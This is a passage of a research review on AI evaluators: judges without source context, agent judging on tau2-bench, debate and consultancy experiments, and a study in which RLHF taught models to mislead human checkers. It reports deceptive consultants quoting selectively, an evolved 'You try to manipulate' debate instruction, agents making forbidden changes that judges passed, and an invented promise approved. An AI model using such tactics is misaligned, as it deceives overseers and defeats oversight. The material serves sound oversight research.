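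On two parts of HaluEval, the source barely helped Gemini. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't use a source that long. For summaries, another experiment supports this explanation. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a small model fine-tuned to detect errors, and removing the source lowered its F1 on HaluEval summaries by 24%. The documents therefore contained usable evidence, which Gemini apparently didn't use.

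In the same test, removing the source lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 on HaluEval's short answers only from 0.97 to 0.96, probably because the wrong answers contain implausible names and numbers. An evaluator that does well on this dataset without the source may do much worse on errors that look reasonable.

On these short answers, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.852 with the supporting knowledge, 0.790 with the answer alone and 0.645 with the answer and the question. It flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, up from 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade the given answer against it, although the prompts were also worded differently.

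Giving a faithfulness judge the context doesn't guarantee that its verdict will depend on it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to grade answers strictly against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the correct references with false ones. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The models often rejected answers that matched the false reference because they believed something else. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own belief. GPT-5 lost only about two points on the same science questions, so the problem is much smaller in some newer models.

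Other kinds of added material have had mixed effects. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found that showing models the previous exchange when they looked for errors in real conversations lowered their performance more often than it raised it, though that exchange may have little to do with the error. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges assessed answers to questions about images. Replacing the image with a blank one made nearly every judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites a result in which supplying the image raised judges' accuracy by less than 5% on another benchmark.

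### Reference answers, wrong sources and excerpts

Many evaluation systems already have a reference answer, a correct output for the same input, which they could give the judge instead of a long or confidential source. FRANK includes a human-written reference summary for each article. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference alone, no better than the 0.565 it reached with neither the reference nor the article. With the article alone it was 0.769, but adding the reference lowered it to 0.618 because Gemini wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%.

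The likely reason is that two good summaries of an article can include different facts. A sentence that the article supports then looks unsupported if the reference leaves out that fact. Comparing two short summaries may also be easier than finding the relevant passage in an article, which would explain why the judge relied on the reference when it had both. Kumar and colleagues offer this interpretation but did not test it.

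The reference answer helped when a question had only one right answer. On HaluEval's short answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the supporting knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Adding the reference to the knowledge raised the score by 0.051. Part of this advantage is automatic, since a correct answer repeats the reference, but the judge also found slightly more of the wrong answers. A reference could therefore replace the source when the output is a date or a dosage, but it is a poor substitute when the output is a summary of an interview, because many different summaries can be sound.

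A wrong source can make a judge look better if recall is the only measure. On RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge documents of similar length that belonged to a different output. Recall rose from 0.607 to 0.761, but false positives rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge flagged more text, and some of it happened to be wrong. With the right documents, recall was 0.923 and there were 7.5 false positives. Placing the right source among ten unrelated documents did less damage than replacing it, lowering recall to 0.873.

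The judge found most of the errors when it saw only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences nearest to each claim in 166 RAGTruth answers, which came to about 11% of the source text. Recall fell from 0.927 with the whole source to 0.908 with only these sentences, and false positives rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Removing these sentences and keeping the other 89% nearly tripled false positives.

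This fits the two-context argument. Excerpts could help when the source is too long to show in full, or when someone with access can release them. But a person or program has to search the full source first. Sentences chosen because they resemble the output's claims are also unlikely to reveal what the output omits.

Small changes in presentation also mattered. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false positives from 3.36 to 2.88, while recall fell by only half a point. But asking the judge to restate a long document before judging a summary of it reduced balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were accurate.

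Extracting the evidence in advance has worked better for agents that operate software through its screens. In *EVIDENT* (2026), the same judge agreed with human annotators on 89% to 97% of agent runs when it read evidence extracted from the screenshots, and on 58% to 72% when it saw the raw screenshots. But extraction can omit relevant details. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the details were missing from the extracted evidence, so the judge could not verify them.

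An incomplete record can also be worse than no record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four judges on answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. Every judge could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document. When the judges were also given a correct line from a register of replacements, they caught all or nearly all of the outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force.

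| Judge | Caught from the two texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete register (of 24) | Caught with a warning that it was incomplete (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges let most of the missed answers pass without comment. Changing the entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. The warning led three judges to catch most of the errors they had stopped catching, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced. Shah and colleagues tested only one kind of error in one collection. The danger would be similar for any judge that receives a partial patient record or case file and treats a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened.

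### Revising on a blind judge's reports

Many systems send a judge's criticisms back to the model that wrote the output and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the judge cannot see the source. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses to IFEval instructions, with 1,664 constraints in total. Each model then revised its own responses after receiving the judge's report, and a program counted how many constraints the revisions satisfied. In other versions of the experiment, the models instead received a report from a judge that could see the source, a request to revise with no feedback, or a correct list of errors from the checking program. The experiment also covered 300 HaluEval questions and 300 GSM8K problems.

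| Feedback | IFEval constraints satisfied | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct error list | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, responses revised using the blind judge's reports scored lower than the originals and 17 points lower than responses revised after a bare request to revise. The models fixed about as many violated constraints with the blind reports (90) as with the bare request (98). But they broke 331 satisfied constraints after the blind reports and only 56 after the bare request. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had wrongly complained about the constraint. The other 146 were side effects of other edits.

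In a sample of 300 responses, the share of satisfied constraints fell from 85% to 73% after one round of blind feedback, to 71% after two rounds, and to 68% after three. Acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the first-round loss from about 10 percentage points to 4.

This blind judge saw neither the instruction nor the constraints, but few real systems hide that much. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the judge saw the user's request without the constraints, much like a judge that sees a question but not the operator's standing instructions. Revising responses based on its reports still lowered the share of satisfied constraints by 8 points, while simply asking for a revision of the same responses raised it by 6.

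The results on the other datasets are less clear. On HaluEval, the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting knowledge, as a deployed judge often would. Its reports lowered accuracy by about 4 points, but the bare request lowered it by 3, and the difference could be due to chance. On arithmetic, the bare request did the most harm because the model changed many solutions that were already right.

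Informed feedback was not reliably useful either. Gemini's informed reports raised IFEval scores by only a point over the bare request, which was within the margin of error in a smaller sample, and slightly lowered arithmetic scores. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed reports improved results on all three datasets and blind reports lowered them on all three, though the arithmetic loss was within the margin of error. The share of complaints that are correct seems to matter most. Both revising models were small, and a stronger one might be better at ignoring wrong complaints.

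### Limits of the evidence from the seven datasets

The three authors are affiliated with a company, Hosho. They share the judges' prompts and the record of predictions only on request. They stored their 37 predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm that the predictions came before the runs. The predictions contained 83 testable parts. Of the 81 tested, 32 met the numerical target, 50 went in the predicted direction and 18 went in the opposite direction. The authors had also seen the main RAGTruth gain and an early version of the FRANK comparison before committing the first prediction. These limitations make the exact sizes of the effects less dependable than the broad advantage of informed judges, which other groups have also found.

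No person checked whether the matching model had credited the judges' complaints correctly. A second language model agreed with the matching model's RAGTruth decisions in 92% of blind cases and 96% of informed ones. On FRANK, the second model credited far fewer complaints than the first, but the drop was about the same for blind and informed judges. Several findings, including those about excerpts and citations, come from a single run with one judge on one dataset. The small gains on long documents come from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and a stronger judge might make better use of such documents.

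### Judging agents that act

When an AI agent changes a record or issues a refund, the context includes the rules it had to follow and the steps it took. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) classifies evaluators by which of these they could access. The test used tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under a written policy. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the AI judge passed the episode.

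Im ran 2,160 such episodes and scored each in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with a correct answer.
- An AI judge read the conversation and the log of tool calls.
- The same judge also received the policy.
- A simple rule compared two facts, whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred.

Two people, who could see the policy and the conversation but none of these verdicts, independently labelled 120 episodes and then settled their disagreements.

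The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was consistent but too lenient. When it judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. With results weighted to represent all the episodes, its verdicts on whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched the human labels 58% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "yes". Showing it the policy raised its agreement to 62%. The simple rule reached 77% and the benchmark's scoring 82%.

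Im also tested stronger judges on the 120 labelled episodes, this time with the full conversations. Human labellers had found a wrong decision about whether or how to change the database in 53 episodes, including 11 forbidden changes, and no fault of any kind in 55.

| Evaluator | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
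| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 34 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 51 | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 40 | 0 | 9 |

The policy hardly affected the weaker judge and made the stronger one reject almost everything. On these counts, GPT-5.6 Sol's balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.62 when it received the policy, whereas source documents made judges of written text more accurate. The difference is possibly because a judge has to interpret a policy before applying it. Even after discussing the criteria, the two human annotators agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of episodes, compared with about 63% expected by chance.

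Unlike the judges, the simple rule had information from the benchmark about whether each task called for a change. A company could specify this for each type of request, but the rule can't be used to check whether the change itself was right. The sample of 11 forbidden changes is small, all the judges came from one company, and the second annotator was Im's colleague.

In the same experiment, Im added a checking model that could block changes to the database but received only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one episode, the order's status began at character 950, so the limit cut off evidence the model needed. The model rejected a legitimate change to the order five times because it couldn't confirm the status, and the system then ended the conversation without making the change.

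Some of the difference between evaluators may come from their instructions rather than from what they can see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, separated the two in a simulated support desk by inserting a single fault into correct runs, so that nearly every faulty run could be compared with a matching correct one. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

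A judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four faults. It flagged the matching sound runs exactly as often, because their requests and replies were identical, so these rates don't show that it detected the faults. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 sound runs. In a later test, Mohammadi gave it every step but asked only whether the reply was satisfactory. The difference between its flag rates on faulty and sound runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

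Checking the steps didn't lead the judge to check the reply against them. In some runs Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The agent's records contained no mention of a subscription, but the judge read all six steps and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The judge caught one of the four invented promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

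## Experiments in which judges question those who have read the text

An evaluator who can't read the context may still be able to question an adviser who can. The adviser could be the tool that wrote the output, another AI model or a person with access to the file, and any of them may be mistaken or dishonest. Researchers have tested how much these advisers help, mostly by asking judges questions about stories that only the advisers can read. These judges are blind evaluators who receive selected pieces of the context. Genuine pieces add information missing from the output, so the judges can exceed the limit on blind accuracy.

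### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, a judge chooses between two answers to a question and can talk to one adviser, the consultant, who has read the text. The experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In debate, two advisers who have both read the text defend opposite answers and can expose each other's lies, as in Kovařík and Carey's model.

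Most of the experiments use QuALITY, a reading test that Richard Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Its question writers read a whole document and wrote questions with four possible answers. Other people answered the questions, either with unlimited time or with 45 seconds to look at the document. The main debate experiments use hard questions, which every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds got wrong, and keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The documents are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so a judge can rarely answer from general knowledge.

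Advisers can quote the story, and a program checks the quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the program marks a quotation as verified if it exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only verified quotations.

Two baselines show how much the advisers help. The lower one is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the two answers. The upper one, the full-information baseline, is the accuracy of a judge who has the whole text. The share of the gap that a method closes is

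share closed = (accuracy with advisers − lower baseline) / (upper baseline − lower baseline)

A judge who rises from 50% to 70%, when the full text would have given 90%, has closed half the gap.

### What a quotation can settle

In an invented example, the hidden story is about a freighter adrift in space, and the question is why Captain Ruiz switched off the distress beacon. One answer is that Ruiz wanted to save power for the air pumps, and the other is that Ruiz wanted to hide from a patrol. Early in the story, Ruiz tells the crew, "The pumps need every watt." Ten pages later, alone in the engine room, Ruiz sees that the batteries could run the pumps and the beacon for a year, and then thinks about the stolen cargo in the hold. The correct answer is therefore that Ruiz wanted to hide from the patrol.

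The debater who defends the power answer quotes the remark to the crew, and the program marks it as verified. So far the judge has good reason to choose the wrong answer. The opponent quotes Ruiz's thoughts about the cargo. The first debater replies that worrying about cargo doesn't explain the beacon, which is a fair point. The opponent then quotes the sentence about the batteries. All three quotations are genuine, and together they suggest that Ruiz lied to the crew. The judge can now choose the right answer, having read three sentences of the story.

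In a consultancy where the consultant defends the power answer, the judge sees only the remark to the crew. The judge might ask whether the story mentions the batteries anywhere else, and the consultant can falsely say no. The program can't check that reply because it contains no quotation. An honest consultant would give the same reply about a story that didn't mention the batteries again, so the judge can't tell whether this one does.

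A verified quotation therefore shows only that certain words appear in the text. The judge still doesn't know whether the speaker was telling the truth, what the surrounding sentences say or whether another passage supports the opposite conclusion. A quotation can even match the text exactly and reverse its meaning. If the story said that Ruiz "did not do it to save power", the program would verify the quotation "do it to save power".

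Khan and colleagues print a real argument with a similar gap. An AI debater had to show that the narrator of a story doesn't regard a con man as a hero. It quoted the narrator's remark "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually" and added, "Nowhere does the narrator express admiration". The program can confirm that the remark is in the story, but "nowhere" is a claim about the whole story, which no quotation can prove. An opponent with the story could disprove it by quoting a single sentence.

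### The first experiments

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems and tested it on images of handwritten digits. Two AI agents saw the whole image, defended different digits and took turns revealing single pixels. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only those pixels. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six that the debaters had chosen. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. If a classifier that sees the whole image is right almost every time, debate closed a little over 70% of the gap between that classifier's accuracy and the judge's accuracy with random pixels in both cases.

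The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them, so every move was like a verified quotation with no commentary. Arguments in words are harder to judge because a debater can also misdescribe the evidence.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested written arguments. People who knew a QuALITY text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the full text, then chose between the answers. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short passages that people had picked out of the text did.

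The same group then added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did no better than without arguments. Having too few rounds is probably not the main reason for these failures, since in later experiments AI judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first clear success on QuALITY in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, as debaters, consultants and judges. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of highlighted quotations from the story. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Each extra round slightly reduced the judge's final score.

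Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The scoring rule penalised confident mistakes and long sessions. Under this rule, the average judge in a consultancy scored worse than a judge would have by declaring the answers equally likely at the start and stopping.

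When Michael and colleagues replaced the human advisers with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared there. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges were right more often when it was lying (87%) than when it was telling the truth (74%). Consultancy therefore looks safer with GPT-4 than it would with a more skilled liar.

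The comparison between debate and consultancy was imperfectly controlled. The group began the debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, and six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team. The difference of ten percentage points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

### More persuasive AI debaters

Khan and colleagues made AI advisers more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a model that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds and were limited to 900 words in total. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements about 47 questions, and AI judges answered the same questions.

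Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In debates, judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read a finished transcript. The benefit of debate therefore seems to come from the debaters arguing against each other rather than from the judge's questions.

| Judge and advisers | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text | Gap closed by consultancy | Gap closed by debate |
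|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% | 56% | 80% |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% | 71% | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 62% | 97% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo judging GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 13% | 62% |

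The accuracies measured for human judges are more reliable than the baselines they are compared with. Michael and colleagues did not test judges with no help or with the full story. Their 50% for judges with no help is roughly the probability that judges gave each answer before the debate began. They estimated the 92.5% for judges with the full story from how often the debaters, who had read it, thought the official answer was right. Khan and colleagues took their 89% for full-text readers from the QuALITY annotators, who had answered a less strictly filtered set of questions, and they expect the true figure to be higher. If full-text readers scored 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap between unaided human judges and full-text readers, instead of 97%.

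The figures for the AI judge are the most reliable because Khan and colleagues measured both baselines directly. In a larger set of 400 questions, debate again closed about 60% of the gap.

The AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate as consultants, who had no opponent, became more persuasive. The result for consultants fits Lang and colleagues' theory, because a model that couldn't see the story selected the arguments. The result for debaters suggests that the same selection can favour the truth when there is an informed opponent.

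Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong human judgements. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater defending the right answer chose poor quotations, and in 26% the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human advisers.

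Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were likely to be right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. An evaluator could likewise send the outputs they are less sure about to someone with the full text. The AI judges were overconfident, so their stated confidence was a worse guide.

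Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations contributed. The AI judge did worst when the advisers could only argue, better when they could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. The advisers' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that selected passages helped people more than arguments did.

### Other hidden texts

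Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the result holds beyond QuALITY. They used nine sets of questions and four AI judges, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro advising the judges. In three of the sets, Gemini had a text that the judges couldn't see. These texts came from QuALITY, Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of difficult science questions.

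When the text was hidden, three of the judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help. Every judge did best when it read the text itself, and debate brought the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, no closer to the accuracy it had with the text. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model makes better use of the text by reading it than through advisers. Evaluators who can read the source have no reason to replace it with a debate.

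When the judge and debaters could all see the same material, as in mathematics and logic questions, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate between copies of itself than with no debate. Much of the benefit on QuALITY therefore seems to come from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked.

Kenton and colleagues also examined what happens when the adviser chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how an ordinary AI tool works. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time. A judge with a single adviser was then more accurate overall than a judge who also heard an opponent, because agreeing with an adviser who is usually right is a good strategy. But the judge found the single adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Such a judge detects almost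 none of the adviser's errors, so its balanced accuracy as a check on the adviser would be close to 0.5. With an opponent present, judges accepted correct answers somewhat less often but noticed far more of the wrong ones.

### Debate strategies that evolve

Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments is a mild form of optimisation. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (October 2025), Reedi, Gaven and colleagues went further by evolving debating instructions over 20 generations. They began with 35 instructions in seven families, such as logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the instructions competed in QuALITY debates, the researchers dropped the losing half of each family, and a model wrote variations on the winners. The researchers kept the losers in one family, which served as a control.

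They ran the process once with persuasion as the goal, keeping instructions that won debates whether or not their side was right, and once with truth as the goal, keeping pairs of instructions that led the judge to the correct answer. They then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used to evolve the instructions with its accuracy on new ones.

Instructions evolved to persuade lost less accuracy on new questions than instructions evolved for truth in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest difference, almost 14 percentage points, came from a run with only three questions. In the three comparisons with 100 questions, the differences were between 0.6 and 3.2 points, and in one of them the instructions evolved for truth lost less. In the one run for which Reedi and colleagues plot the relationship, more persuasive instructions also led the judge to the right answer more often. This supports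 Khan and colleagues' finding, although the test used only ten questions and a small model.

In a 100-question run from the same study, the logic family led for most of it, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. One deception instruction that lasted until at least the 15th generation was "You try to manipulate". The debaters were not told to quote the story, and the judge was not told of any check on quotations, so an invented fact could pass unnoticed unless the opponent objected. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only goal, because it can reward deceptive strategies. They don't report results for a judge without help or for one with the full story, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two the evolved debaters closed.

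### When the gap is one of ability

In two studies from 2026, the judge can see everything relevant but is less able than the advisers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic present.

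In results published in May, debate improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models. The gains were 14 to 16 points on a scale that averages the F1 score for correct solutions and the F1 score for incorrect ones, although one gain shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from better verdicts on wrong solutions. Debate had no measurable effect in the other two pairings.

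Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that distinguished the successful pairings from the unsuccessful ones: the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. One of the judges that gained nothing, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic in the transcript. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so five pairings are too few to tell which matters more.

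The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds of argument changed little. A single independent critique takes less work than a debate and may be all a judge needs for this kind of task.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge who already holds a wrong belief. Their October study covered 10 scientific and technological topics that few people know well. A judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended them, and chose again. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might first choose a false statement about American policy in the 1970s.

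The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a wrong general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers combined the judgements of several people and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The experiment had no hidden text, so it had no full-text baseline, but 57.6% is still a poor score when guessing gives 50%.

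AI judges showed no comparable improvement in most tests. Among judges not told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and three other commercial models changed little or by amounts that could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a wrong belief. Debate made some of these judges more accurate, most clearly Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but made others even less accurate.

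Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already has. The model judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they started with high scores and had little to gain. The human judges knew less and learned something new from the debates. The researchers also suggest, tentatively, that the advisers must be more capable than the judge, but not so much more that the judge can't follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in capability, and the small open models too weak to evaluate their arguments.

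Differences in the set-up could also explain part of the result. People's wrong beliefs were their own, but the models got theirs from a prompt that told them to keep to a point of view and also to abandon it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them.

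Debate therefore still helps somewhat when the gap is in ability, but the benefit depends much more on the judge and the advisers. The failures among AI judges in the October study are weak evidence about judging a summary of a confidential record. A model can't have learned that record's contents in training, so it is more like the AI judge on QuALITY, which started near chance and gained 28 points.

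### Audits without an honest opponent

An ordinary audit of an AI tool resembles consultancy more than debate, because the tool has read the context, the auditor hasn't, and nobody else is present to contradict the tool. Human judges with a single adviser still closed between 56% and 71% of the gap, but they knew that the adviser was wrong half the time. Users of a tool that is usually right have less reason to be suspicious, and the judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment found such an adviser no less convincing when it was wrong. The typical failure in consultancy was selective quotation, a form of omission and shifted emphasis, which are among the errors that a blind evaluator is least able to see.

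An operator could create an opponent by giving a second model the same context and asking it to argue against the output. This could work when the context is too long for the auditor to read, because the auditor would read a few quoted sentences instead of thousands of pages. Human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When the context is secret, even that may be too much, because the most relevant 3.5% of a patient's record could well include the diagnosis that the auditor isn't allowed to see. Someone also has to run the quotation checker on the full record, so the auditor has to trust that person or be able to inspect the system.

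An opponent with access to the text may still fail to challenge a wrong answer. In the QuALITY experiments, the researchers always assigned one debater to defend the correct answer. Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether to agree, and most of its mistakes were approving wrong solutions. A second copy of the tool might also misread the record in the same way as the first, and the auditor would then hear no objection. The auditor has more reason for doubt if the same company supplies both models and wants a good result.

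The opponent's silence is informative only if the opponent would probably have found a real error. For example, no quotation from the record can prove that "no allergies" in a clinical note is true, though one line can refute it if it is false. If the opponent finds nothing, the auditor has to judge how thorough the search was. In most of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues examined, the debater with the right answer had the whole story and still did not choose the best evidence. Those stories were about 5,000 words long, and a care record that spans decades has far more places where an opponent could miss something.

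The questions also differ in form. A QuALITY judge receives one right answer and one wrong answer, but a summary may contain 40 statements, any number of which may be faulty. An auditor could ask whether the record supports each statement, but wouldn't know to ask about an important fact that the summary omits. An opponent could instead be asked to name the most serious omission and quote the relevant passage from the record, though none of these experiments tested this.

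Even when no one argues against the tool, an auditor can ask it for verified quotations and give little weight to its explanations. In Khan and colleagues' test with the AI judge, quotations without arguments gave the best results in both consultancy and debate. If the tool can't produce a quotation for a statement that should have one, such as a dose or a date, the auditor has a specific reason to have someone check the record. But even if every statement has a genuine quotation, another passage in the record may contradict it.

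## Experiments on people reading polished AI text

A reader with no adviser to question has only the text to go on. As the calculation about polish showed, better writing removes some of the clumsiness that used to accompany errors, so readers who relied on clumsiness to spot errors should now miss more of them. Most researchers who have tested how people read AI text let their readers see at least part of the source, or chose readers who had seen it a day or two earlier. A blind evaluator knows less than those readers and would probably miss most of the errors they missed.

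### Answers trained to win approval

Lang and colleagues predicted that training on people's verdicts can favour work that only looks good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by measuring how well people could check the outputs of two small models before and after such training.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, decided which answer was correct. They had the whole passage but only three minutes, which was not enough time to read it all. In the other task, ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could see both, and could write and run their own tests.

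The training rewarded human approval or a proxy for it. On QuALITY, the reward came from a second model trained to predict human judgements, using either the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges or votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train such a model. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

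| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After training | All verdicts that were mistaken, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on QuALITY arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After that training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Wen and colleagues call the approval of a wrong output a false positive. For the evaluator it is a missed error, so recall, the share of wrong outputs that people caught, fell from 59% to 35% in the first row, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

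The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes in both cases, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each of the three comparisons, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

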